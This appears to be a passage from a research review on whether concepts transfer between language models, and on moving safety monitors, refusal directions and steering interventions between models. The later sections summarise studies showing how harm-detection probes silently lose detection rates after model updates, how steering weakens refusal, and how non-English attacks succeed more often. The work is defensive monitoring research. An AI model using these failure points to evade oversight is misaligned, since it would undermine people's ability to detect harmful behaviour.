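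Grant tested the method mainly on small networks that count symbols and then produce the same number of responses. The method could exchange counts between recurrent networks with different seeds. It worked with as few as four shared dimensions, while a stitching map was nearly perfect with two. Exchanges between recurrent networks and transformers mostly failed, even though their hidden states were fairly similar by CKA. Earlier work had shown that these transformers recount the symbols at each step instead of storing a running count, which would explain the failure.

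The method also gave lower scores for networks trained on different number tasks, although DAS could find a number variable in each network separately. The method therefore does not align every pair of networks that represent numbers. Grant also fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to be toxic or non-toxic. Exchanges worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one, but exchanges between two non-toxic models did not have this advantage. All the copies came from one model, so the result is weak evidence about models trained independently.

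Model Alignment Search still trains its rotations on behaviour, so it could find a dormant pathway, and Grant acknowledges that it may not remove all irrelevant activity. Requiring exchanges to work in both directions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### What a successful exchange establishes

Activations outside the normal range are a warning sign but do not by themselves invalidate an intervention. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, even patching the correct direction gives activations of (1, 0, 5), which no input could produce because the first and third units are always equal. Changing one concept while holding everything else fixed will often create a combination that never occurs naturally. Abnormal activations are a stronger objection if the effect appears only after a change much larger than the normal differences between inputs.

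In the same network, different directions can also have the same effect, so similar effects in two models do not prove that their directions correspond. A researcher can reduce this ambiguity by fitting the map on unrelated text, computing the direction without using the intervention's effect, and then testing several behaviours. For example, a truth direction should affect both yes-or-no answers and the choice between two sentence completions. A direction that only makes "yes" more likely would fail the second test.

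Suppose a mapped value for grammatical number changes B's verb from "are" to "is", the controls do not, and the effect is no larger than that of whole-vector patching in B. The two models' representations of number are then interchangeable for choosing verbs, at the tested layers and in sentences like those tested. They may not be interchangeable for choosing pronouns, and the rest of the activations may differ completely. In Grant's recurrent networks, four of the 128 dimensions were enough to exchange counts, so the exchange did not test the other 124.

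## A study design that separates the two explanations

If a direction for false statements in one language model matches a direction in another, the models may share the concept. But the match could also come from wording that the test sets share, leaked labels, a common training corpus, or a measure that gives unrelated models high scores. A single test usually rules out only one or two of these alternatives, so the design below applies several tests to one concept, the falsehood of simple factual statements. The tests are chosen so that each alternative predicts at least one result that a shared concept would not produce.

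### Crossing falsehood with everything else

The team varies six other things:

- **Wording:** four sentence templates, each affirmative and negated.
- **Topic:** geography, biology and arithmetic.
- **Format:** a bare statement, an answer to a question, or a line of dialogue.
- **Label source:** a database, or people who check the statements without seeing the database.
- **Language:** five languages, with at least two scripts.
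- **Model:** several families from different developers.

Crossing wording, topic, format and language gives 360 combinations. Each combination has 20 true and 20 false statements, so none of the four factors predicts the label, and every model processes 14,400 statements in total. Each statement has a label from both sources, and the statements where those labels differ show which source a probe's predictions match.

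Some of the material already exists. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) has 1,500 claims in several languages, and each false claim differs from its true counterpart only in the object. In every language, the false object comes from the same position in a list of candidates. But three of its 18 templates (twin cities, shared borders and official languages) supply two thirds of the claims. *SWORD* (2026) has 20,000 statements in eight languages, with four distorted versions of each true one. One language model generated all of them, so they may share its style. The team would have to add negated versions and other formats to both.

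Testing several languages in several models can reveal differences that a study of one model would miss. Li and Kim also tested their grammaticality probes across six languages in five models. Moving to another language barely reduced the share of successful probes in the Llama models, but reduced it drastically in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Results from Llama alone would have suggested that language models in general have representations of grammaticality that carry over between languages.

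Crossing also helps check whether the template produces the match. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) compares directions for the same concept under different templates with directions for different concepts under the same template. The same-concept directions were much more alike. The template would be the more likely source of the match if two falsehood directions from different templates were less alike than a falsehood direction and a sentiment direction from the same template.

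### Held-out data and choices made in advance

The team keeps whole datasets, languages and model families out of training, since a random split would leave the same templates in both the training and test sets. It fits the maps between models only on unrelated neutral text, or on translations of such text when the models use different languages. Before looking at any held-out result, the team writes down which layers, measures and thresholds it will use.

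The team can pick each model's layer on the training datasets and then freeze that choice, but those datasets must include negated statements, because the probes of Poulis and colleagues reversed on these at some layers. The team also has to fix the steering strength. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares directions at the same level of side effects, so that a direction cannot score better just by disrupting the model more.

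The probe might count as successful if it reaches an AUROC of at least 0.8 on every held-out dataset and closes at least half the gap between a wording-only baseline's AUROC and a perfect 1.0. The team would train and test the baseline on the same datasets as the probe.

The team has to check that each probe works on its own data before interpreting any transfer score. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes for subject-verb agreement in 17 languages and tested each on the other 16. Transfer fell as the linguistic distance between the languages increased (a correlation of −0.66), as we would expect if similar languages share more of the representation. But four of the probes performed at chance even on their own language. Without those four languages, the correlation was −0.47, so distance explained about half as much of the variance in transfer.

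A direction also has to be repeatable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) measures repeatability for sentiment by splitting the topics into two halves, computing a direction from each half and comparing the two directions. If the same test for falsehood gives a cosine of 0.6 within each model, then a cosine of 0.6 between the models is about as high as it could be with that much data, and is not evidence that their falsehood directions differ.

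### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that only one explanation applies in each case. The shared wording is a cue that remains after translation, the leaked label is an instruction to lie before every false statement, and the inflated measure is one with a high chance level. Predictions in bold differ from those for a shared concept.

| Test | Shared concept | Shared wording | Leaked label | Shared corpus | Inflated measure |
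|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New topic, same template | High | High | High | High | High |
| Same statements, translated | High | High | High | High | High |
| New model family, similar corpus | High | High | High | High | High |
| New template without the old cues | High | **Low** | High | High | High |
| Both instructions before true and false statements | High | High | **Low** | High | High |
| Models trained on very different corpora | High | High | High | **Low** | High |
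| Pairs or labels shuffled | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance | **High** |
| Untrained models | Low | **Often high** | **Often high** | Low | **High** |
| Mapped direction changes true/false judgments | Yes | **Probably not** | **Probably not** | Yes | **No** |

The tests in the top three rows are common in published work, but they cannot separate the two explanations, even when repeated. Each test in the next four rows isolates one alternative. The tests in the last two rows help confirm the result but do not rule out the shared corpus as an explanation.

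Results will often partly support both explanations. If a probe's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.75 on a new template, the probe probably uses both the concept and the old template's cues. The interpretation of one row can also depend on the result in another. A low score between models trained on different corpora means little if the probe already failed on a new template within one model.

### Why independent tests matter more than many tests

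Suppose the team starts out undecided about whether the models share the concept or the datasets share only a template. Using Bayes' rule, the team multiplies its odds that the models share the concept by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if they share the concept divided by its probability if the datasets share only a template.

The team expects transfer to a new dataset with the same template to succeed with probability 0.9 if the concept is shared and 0.8 if only the template is shared. Success therefore multiplies the odds that the concept is shared by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. On a dataset without the template, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so success multiplies the odds by 9.

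| Successful transfer to | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the concept is shared |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset with the template | 1.1 | 53% |
| Ten datasets with the template, if their results were independent | 3.2 | 76% |
| Ten datasets with the template, if they all succeed or fail together | 1.1 | 53% |
| One dataset without the template | 9 | 90% |

The ten datasets with the template would be weaker evidence than the one without it even if their results were independent. They aren't, because a probe that exploits the template on one dataset will usually exploit it on the others. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, describes a standard correction for repeated measurements. If n results have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is equivalent to an average of only n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent results. With ρ = 0.9, ten datasets are equivalent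 to about 1.1 independent ones.

The ratio of 9 depends on how sure the team is that it removed the template's cues. If there is a 30% chance that the cues survived unnoticed, the probability of success without a shared concept rises from 0.1 to 0.31, and the ratio falls to 2.9. Checking one new dataset for leftover cues can therefore be more useful than collecting ten similar datasets.

Philosophers of science call the general principle the variety-of-evidence thesis. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, used a model of possibly unreliable instruments to show that the thesis can fail. If an unreliable instrument gives random readings, ten positive readings from one instrument are a sign that it works. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that the thesis holds if unreliable instruments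 are systematically biased, because a biased instrument would repeat the same error ten times. A shared template is a bias of this kind. However, Claveau also found that when independence comes in degrees, more independence does not always give stronger confirmation, and Claveau and Grenier (2017) call the thesis "an exception-prone rule of thumb" at best. The team is therefore safer estimating the two probabilities for each test than assuming that variety always helps.

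The same reasoning applies to error bars. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) has 6,684 test items but only 115 templates, so its error bars account for similarity between items from the same template. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing sample sizes on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, instead of the number of responses. All the cells in a row of a transfer-score table use the same trained probe, so Merzouk and colleagues present their pooled significance tests only as summaries. Models are also units, and according to *GYROval*, comparisons of 11 to 20 models with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have a true rate of 8–12%.

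### Planted concepts

If the team finds no match, the models may not share the concept, or the method may be unable to detect it. To distinguish these possibilities, the team can run a positive control, in which it plants the same concept in both models and checks whether the method finds it. It also runs a negative control on models that share no concepts, to check that the method reports no match.

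In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) ran both controls for a sparse autoencoder shared by several language models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they all use the same list of features. About half the time during training, the models jointly determine which features activate. The rest of the time, one model picked at random determines this alone, so that the autoencoder also works with a single model.

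For the controls, the researchers planted 512 concepts in three synthetic models with 256, 192 and 128 dimensions, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The shared list recovered the planted concepts exactly as well as separate autoencoders whose features were matched freely afterwards. In the control without sharing, recovery fell sharply. Forcing the models to use one list therefore did not lose any planted concepts, and the method's success depended on the data.

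They then trained the autoencoder on four real models with one to two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It explained 96.6% as much variance as separate autoencoders did. When features were selected separately for each model, the median correlation between a feature's activations in two models was 0.79, compared with 0.43 for separate autoencoders matched afterwards. Even two autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds reached only 0.77.

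The training objective encourages this agreement, because each model's features must also help reconstruct the other models' activations. In an earlier, smaller run, removing that requirement lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Ognev and colleagues compared their scores with those of shuffled features, which were about zero, but they shuffled only after training. Retraining on mismatched texts, so that each model reads a different passage, would show how much agreement the objective can produce by itself in real models.

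They also tested the autoencoder on Wikipedia, which was not in its training data, and the median correlation was still 0.72. They conclude that the sharing is "a property of the models, not of the shared training text". This is true of the autoencoder's training text, but the language models all learned from large amounts of web text, and the test does not address that overlap.

The evidence that the models use these features in the same way is more mixed. Ognev and colleagues steered each model with 12 features and had another language model, blind to the condition, judge whether the concept appeared in the output. Steering at a strength typical of the feature's strongest natural activations raised the share of texts containing the concept by 16 to 22 percentage points. Random features of equal size changed that share by at most 4 points. Features for broad topics, such as geological layers,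 often worked at higher strengths, while features that detect particular words, such as the names of months, never did.

For the falsehood study, the team could plant an extra direction in the activations of two real models, with a known rotation relating the two copies, and vary its strength. If the method misses a planted direction that accounts for 1% of the variance, its failure to find a shared falsehood direction of that size is not evidence that none exists. The team could also plant an artifact by adding "reportedly" to most false statements, to check that the new templates expose it. However, a planted concept is linear and cleanly separated by construction, so a method that finds it might still miss a real concept that is neither.

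### Two crossed studies

*Rift*, the small deception study whose probe transferred perfectly between topics, also varied both the model family and the way of eliciting lies. The model either played a role in a story or tried to win a game by making the user believe something false. The study compared models through relative representations, with 48 neutral prompts as anchors. Probes trained on one family had a mean AUROC of 0.93 on another family with the same kind of lie. When the kind of lie changed as well, the mean fell to 0.82, so part of the transfer between families depended on the format.

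Both formats still told the model to mislead, so the instruction could leak the label in either one. Another problem was that the deceptive prompts were longer. When the honest prompts were padded to match, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87–0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost 0. The padding itself disturbed Phi-3's activations, so the cause of the drop is unclear. With only 24 facts, the study is most useful for showing how each added factor can change the conclusion.

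Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, tested each of two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on both Python and Rust. Because a programming language has a fixed grammar, Wilam could list the concepts in advance (58 for Python, such as the "for" loop, and 57 for Rust). For each concept, 50 prompts used the construct properly, and others put its keyword in a comment, a string or a variable name. Wilam recorded the set A of neurons active across all the proper uses and the set B for the misplaced keywords. The main measure is the share of A that is not in B, which separates the concept from its keyword.

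| What Wilam compared | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts have the largest share of their own neurons | The two models' rankings correlate at 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust | Shared by the models |
| The layer where that share peaks | Layers 17–19 of 28 in Qwen, 6–7 of 32 in DeepSeek, for both languages | Depends on the model |
| The average share | Two to three times higher for Rust than for Python in both models | Depends on the language |

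A study with one language or one model could not have separated these patterns. The choice of layer also matters for the falsehood study, because always measuring 60% of the way through the model would suit Qwen here but miss the peak in DeepSeek. The peak also depends on the measure, since linear probes on Qwen distinguished Python constructs from misplaced keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer.

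Wilam concludes that models share what they represent but not how they organise it. However, the rankings could agree because of the keywords rather than the models. Both models read the same prompts, and Wilam says the measure depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, and "for" is more ambiguous than "import". A second set of prompts for the same concepts would show how much of the ranking comes from the prompts, and whether 0.64 is low or close to the highest correlation that such noisy rankings allow.

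The causal evidence covers only Python in Qwen. Wilam switched off the neurons specific to a concept and checked whether this hurt predictions more when the construct was in its proper role. Of seven concepts, four passed clearly, two passed narrowly, and "break" failed. The two models differ in corpus, architecture and random seed, so the study cannot show which of these causes the difference in layers.

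### Models trained on different corpora

Testing the shared-corpus explanation is the hardest part of the design because it requires models that learned from different text. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that complete independence is unattainable for today's large models. Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo were all trained on overlapping collections of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia.

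Researchers can control the corpus fully if they train small models themselves. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They used 3,000 common English words to fit rotations between the models. They then compared the positions of 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as where "wedding dress" falls between red and white. To allow for ordinary variation in training, they subtracted the average difference between English-only models with different seeds.

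The bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than this baseline in all 32 comparisons, whether the models were matched on the amount of English seen or on training steps. An affine map did not remove the difference. The rest of the corpus can therefore change how a model represents English concepts, even if a rotation aligns the common words well. The size of the change depends on the measure, and the difference in the concepts' nearest neighbours was close to the baseline. The evidence is limited to small models, with one seed per bilingual condition and only three pairs of seeds for the baseline.

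Giving the models separate English documents made no consistent difference, but those documents came from the same source and probably covered similar material.

Several existing model families come close to what the falsehood study needs. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) combines two of them in a study of social bias. It uses ten PolyPythias models, which differ only in their random seed, to measure ordinary variation, and 25 one-billion-parameter DataDecide models to measure the effect of the corpus. According to *DataDecide* (2025), the full family covers 25 corpora and 14 model sizes. But many of these corpora are different filterings and mixtures of web text, so they vary much less than their number suggests. The monolingual models that Zhou and colleagues compared were trained on corpora that differ more, but those corpora may still describe the same people and events.

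Models trained only on historical text exclude the modern web altogether.

| Model | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English from before 1930 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 |

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) surveys models trained on historical text and adds some trained on Polish text from before 1918. Comparing one of these Polish models with a modern English one would change the language, the period and almost all of the documents at once. The training data would still not be completely separate, because modern corpora also contain digitised old books.

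These models are also weaker than modern ones, and much of their training text comes from imperfect scans. A failed match would therefore mean little unless a probe trained on the historical model itself could detect false statements. The team would have to use mostly statements about facts that people knew in both periods.

The exceptions could be the most informative test. Most geologists in 1913 believed that the continents had never moved. If the two models share a representation of falsehood, and each has learned the view of its time, the mapped direction should classify "The continents have never moved" as true in the historical model and false in the modern one. Models that had only learned the same claims from the same pages could not produce this pattern. However, a direction that tracks how likely a text is could also produce it, because each model would assign its own period's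 view a higher probability. The team would therefore need to test negated versions of these statements too.

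## Transferring safety monitors and interventions

A developer who replaces one language model with another has to decide which safety tools and findings still apply. Repeating a full study for every replacement would be slow, so it helps to know how much universality each use requires. The developer might want to reuse a monitor, which reads a concept such as harmful intent from activations, or an intervention, such as a steering vector that makes a model more cautious. Or they might only want to assume that a safety finding about the old model also holds for the new one.

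### What each use requires

| | Monitor | Intervention | Safety finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The new model and the inputs it will receive in use | The same, plus unrelated tasks that the vector could disturb | Every model and language to which the team applies the finding |
| Transformation | A linear map with an offset, and a threshold set on the new model | A linear map, and a strength set on the new model | None, if the finding does not depend on the models' axes |
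| Grain | Fine enough to separate rare harmful cases from similar harmless ones | Fine enough to change one behaviour and leave others alone | As fine as the finding itself |
| Role | Decodable | Used by the model | The same causal role, with a similar strength |

A monitor can work even if the model never uses the concept, because the monitor only has to read it. An intervention fails in that case. Conversely, a steering vector can usefully change average behaviour without separating individual cases well enough for a monitor.

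Applying a safety finding to another model doesn't require computing a map between the two models' activations, but whether the finding still holds depends on exactly what it claims. If a linear probe can detect lies in one model, a linear probe can also detect them in any model whose activations are related by an invertible linear map. A finding about angles between directions carries over only when the activations differ by a rotation and a change of scale. The claim "Removing this representation makes the model unsafe" also depends on how the rest of the network uses the representation, which no map between activations can establish.

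### Carrying a direction and a probe through a map

Suppose model B's activations for an input are Mh + c, where h is model A's activation vector for the same input, M is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so c cancels out. Transferring a probe with weights w and offset b from A to B changes its offset to b − w·M⁻¹c.

When a linear map M converts one model's activations to another's, a steering vector d becomes Md, while probe weights w become (M⁻¹)ᵀw, which keeps the probe's scores the same. The two rules agree only when M acts as a rotation or reflection. The same rules apply to the last-layer map between models with identical outputs.

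For example, suppose B's first activation equals A's and its second is ten times A's. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), while the probe weights (1, 1) become (1, 0.1). Adding the vector still raises the probe's score by 2, as it did in A. If a researcher also applied M to the weights, they would become (1, 10), and the second activation would count 100 times as much as it should.

When the models have different widths, M has no inverse. For this reason, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained two affine maps together, one from the smaller model to the larger and one back, with a penalty that made each nearly undo the other. The first map transfers steering vectors to the larger model. To use the smaller model's probe on the larger model, researchers apply the second map to the larger model's activations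 and run the probe on the result. Transferring sparse autoencoders requires both maps, because their encoders take activations as input and their decoders output them.

In this arrangement, a probe from Pythia-70m, whose activations have 512 entries, can read at most 512 of the 768 dimensions in Pythia-160m. If the larger model represents a concept only in the other 256, the transferred probe cannot detect it.

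### Monitors moved between models

Chen and colleagues tested probes on eight classification datasets. A probe that read Pythia-70m's activations directly, when transferred to Pythia-160m through the map, was about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160m. Probes that used only a few sparse-autoencoder features did less well. On most datasets, they beat probes on random features without retraining, but they had to be retrained to come close to the probes trained on Pythia-160m.

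In a harder test of the maps, Chen and colleagues ran the early layers of Gemma-2-2B and continued in the later layers of Gemma-2-9B. The prediction loss was 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the small model alone and 2.36 for the large one. A map can therefore transfer a probe well and still lose much of the information the model uses for prediction. All the model pairs also came from one family and were trained on the same data, so the shared data could explain the transfer.

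A small solo project compared transfer within and between model families, using models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and maps fitted on 10,000 general texts. From one Llama model to another, a toxicity probe was 74% accurate and a sentiment probe 67–75%. Between Gemma and Qwen, the toxicity probe was 64% accurate and the sentiment probe was at about chance. These results deserve little weight because they cover only one pair of models of each kind. Some of the failures may also come from how the maps were fitted. On a third task, sorting news by topic, the general map between Gemma and Qwen scored 71%, while a map fitted on the task's own texts scored 50%. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, harmfulness probes had an AUROC of 0.97 after moving to another model, which suggests that careful choices of data and probe can do much better.

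### Interventions moved between models

Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors that make a model answer in a chosen language. The vectors worked on average, but their effect varied widely between languages. For some languages, the transferred vector did about as well as the receiving model's own, while for others it did almost nothing. Transfer tended to work better for more common languages.

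Other groups have applied the idea to safety. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Oozeer and colleagues learned maps between language models that transferred interventions such as the removal of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) extended this to tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. Tool calls are a separate concern because a model can refuse a request in words and still issue the harmful command.

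Bonás and colleagues estimated a direction for unsafe tool calls in a small model and mapped it into a larger one from the same family. They fitted the map only on harmless inputs. Steering away from unsafe calls lowered their rate by 7.7 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and by 35.2 points in Llama-3.1-70B. Random directions changed the rates by at most 1.6 points, and accuracy on ordinary tool tasks fell by less than 3 points in every experiment.

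Other language models judged which calls were unsafe, and the reduction for the 70B model ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge, so the sign of the effect is clearer than its size. In another test of the 70B model, a direction computed from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the transferred one, so random directions may be too weak a control. The direction transferred without labelled examples from the larger model, but the finished intervention needed them because the method used that model's own behaviour to choose the steering strength.

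Poppi and colleagues moved a safety direction from language models to image generators. They computed the direction from 1,000 pairs of prompts describing nearly the same scene with and without unsafe content, and fitted the maps on 27,000 harmless texts. The table shows results for a direction from Llama-3.1-8B, and lower is better for both measures. "Unsafe" is the share of images that automatic detectors flagged. FID measures how far images for ordinary captions depart from a reference set.

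| Steering vector | Flux1-Schnell: unsafe | FID | Z-Image-Turbo: unsafe | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 29.2 | 30.4% | 31.7 |
| Random | 28.1% | 31.8 | 17.1% | 45.8 |
| Generator's own | 8.5% | 35.3 | 9.1% | 42.1 |
| Transferred by an orthogonal map | 3.8% | 34.4 | 0.2% | 73.5 |
| Transferred by a regularised linear map | 11.0% | 35.5 | 10.5% | 42.2 |

The regularised linear map gave almost the same results as the generator's own direction, with the same loss of image quality, which is good evidence that the direction transfers. The 0.2% for Z-Image-Turbo partly reflects general disruption. That generator's images also changed the most, and even a random vector removed nearly half of the unsafe ones.

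Poppi and colleagues conclude that safety directions persist across architectures and modalities. However, they added the vector to each generator's text encoder, which is a language model or something close to one. The experiment therefore shows that different text models represent descriptions of violence or nudity in similar ways. It does not test whether the image-generating parts share that representation. Recognising a violent description is also different from deciding to refuse.

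### Safety directions across languages

No map is needed within a single multilingual model, because it processes every language in the same activation space. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied refusal in 14 languages, using English prompts and their translations. It found that the refusal directions were roughly parallel, and that a direction from any language in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests also influenced refusal in the others. The restriction to languages with reliable refusal matters because the models often failed to refuse harmful requests in Yoruba.

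Yoruba was also the only language in the study with very little training data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after adding the English refusal direction, which should make the model more cautious.

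| Language | Complied before | Complied after |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

Ivanova concludes that universality here is "graded rather than binary". The English direction has some effect in all three languages, but only Belarusian reaches the low rate that a safety tool would need. In the reverse test, directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. A possible reason is that the activations for harmful and harmless prompts are less separated in some languages than in others. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate clusters and 0 means overlapping ones, they scored 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and about 0.05 in Bashkir.

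The poor separation could mean that the model barely understands Bashkir, or that it understands the request but has not learned to treat it as harmful. These problems need different remedies, and a probe trained on Bashkir prompts could help distinguish them. If the probe worked, the model would contain the information needed to detect harmful requests, and a monitor could use it even though the model does not use it to refuse. Both studies also use only prompts translated from English, so neither tests requests as native speakers would write them.

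The results for tool calls vary similarly. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bonás and colleagues found that a direction estimated in one language cut unsafe calls by 44 percentage points in that language and by 20 points in the others. Directions from other languages helped least in Hindi, where they cut unsafe calls by 5 points, compared with 40 points for the Hindi direction. A direction estimated from five other languages combined cut unsafe calls in Arabic by 22 points, although only 11 test scenarios had Arabic translations.

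Training a monitor on more languages does not reliably help either. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) retrained a harm probe on ten languages to see whether English-only training explained a gap on one of its tests. The mean AUROC across four model families fell by 0.006, with a rise in Mistral and a drop in the other three.

### Several refusal directions and unwanted side effects

Two models that share one refusal direction may still differ in others. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, cite work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found multiple directions that influence refusal independently of one another. A monitor that reads only the shared direction could miss changes in refusal that come from elsewhere.

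Li and Kasneci show that this also matters for interventions unrelated to refusal. They steered three models on behaviours such as self-awareness and measured how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests, most of which were disguised to get past safety training.

| Model | No steering | Ordinary steering vector | Vector without the known refusal direction | Vector without a learned direction |
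|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Steering weakened safety in every model. Removing the known refusal direction from the steering vector repaired only part of the damage. Li and Kasneci then searched for the component that caused the harm, with constraints that preserved the steering effect and limited refusals of harmless requests. Removing that component brought two models below their original rates and the third close to its own.

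A steering vector that is perpendicular to every refusal direction in one model may not be perpendicular to the refusal directions in another model after a linear map moves it there, because a linear map can change angles. A team would therefore have to repeat its safety tests after moving a vector, even if the vector had no side effects in the original model and has the intended effect in the new one.

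### Findings that do not carry over

Safety findings can fail to generalise even when representations are similar. Bonás and colleagues compared each of three models with a copy compressed to four bits per weight. Compression produced more unsafe tool calls in the Qwen and Ministral models but fewer in Llama. A team that tested only Qwen and Ministral might have concluded that compression makes models less safe.

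Such assumptions often come from English test results. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) compares three large models on safety tests in English and translated into five Indian languages. Attacks that relied on adversarial phrasing succeeded much more often in the Indian languages than in English, and attacks whose harm depended on context succeeded moderately more often. Good results in English therefore don't show that a model is equally safe in other languages.

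A working monitor does not show that the model still behaves safely. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, cite a study of compressed models in which a harm probe could keep its AUROC without any guarantee that the model still refused harmful requests. An update can damage a model's ability to refuse such requests without damaging its ability to recognise them.

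### The same AUROC with a different miss rate

Most transfer studies report AUROC, which depends only on how a probe ranks examples. A deployed monitor also needs a threshold. If every score shifts by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but the monitor may flag different examples at the same threshold.

Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless requests and 2.33 for harmful ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. The team sets the threshold at 2.33, which flags 1% of harmless requests, and then updates the model. The last two columns assume a million requests, of which 100 are harmful.

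| Change in all scores | AUROC | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 50% | 1% | 50 | 10,000 |
| Down by 1 | 0.95 | 16% | 0.04% | 84 | 440 |
| Up by 1 | 0.95 | 84% | 9% | 16 | 92,000 |

After the downward shift, the monitor misses 84 harmful requests instead of 50, and the only visible sign is a drop in false alarms, which looks like an improvement. After the upward shift, it catches more harmful requests, but its reviewers may not be able to keep up.

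Shire and Kim measured such shifts in real models. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with a publicly released successor or a later training stage. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version caused the largest increase, raising false alarms from 1.0% to 15.1%. When the instruction-tuned model was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. CKA did not reveal such changes either. It was at least 0.99 at every layer tested between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, yet false alarms roughly tripled.

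To correct the false-alarm rate, Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold using the prompts' scores. In the nine comparisons that tested this, the false-alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target, so a 1% target gave between 0.98% and 1.02%. This method needs no new labels, but the stored prompts must resemble the requests the new model will receive. It also does not guarantee the old detection rate. In the first Mistral example, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

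A monitor's threshold still needs to be reset for a new model, even with a map between the models. When Shire and Kim used a regularised linear map to bring the new activations into the old model's space, the AUROC held up, but the false-alarm rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With an orthogonal map, it was off by that much in 13 of 27. A claim that a monitor transfers "up to a linear map" is therefore incomplete without a statement of who sets the threshold and on what data.

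### Drift after further training

Further training can also damage the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four concepts in two models and then updated the models in 12 ways. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantized model in 54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with drops this large in 57% of cases. Probes that separated safe requests from similarly worded unsafe ones had such drops in 8%.

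The averages again understate the effect on a strict monitor. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, but the median share of cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. Here a new threshold would not have helped, because the second measure already allows for one. The ranking had worsened mainly among the highest-scoring harmless examples, which determine the threshold at a low false-alarm rate.

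In most cases the concept was still present in the updated activations, and probes that Duan retrained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In a separate test, a map fitted on unlabelled pairs of old and new activations repaired all 111 damaged probes, while random rotations and maps fitted on shuffled pairs made them worse. However, the standard for a repair was lenient. A probe counted as repaired if the map recovered half of its lost AUROC or raised its AUROC above 0.70, and the test did not measure performance at a fixed threshold.

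Drift can be faster when a model is still learning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A rotation undid about half of the drift, and undoing all of it required a map that also changed angles or lengths. Since a rotation may not align even a single model with its own earlier version, it is a doubtful default for aligning two different models.

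### Rare cases and deployed monitors

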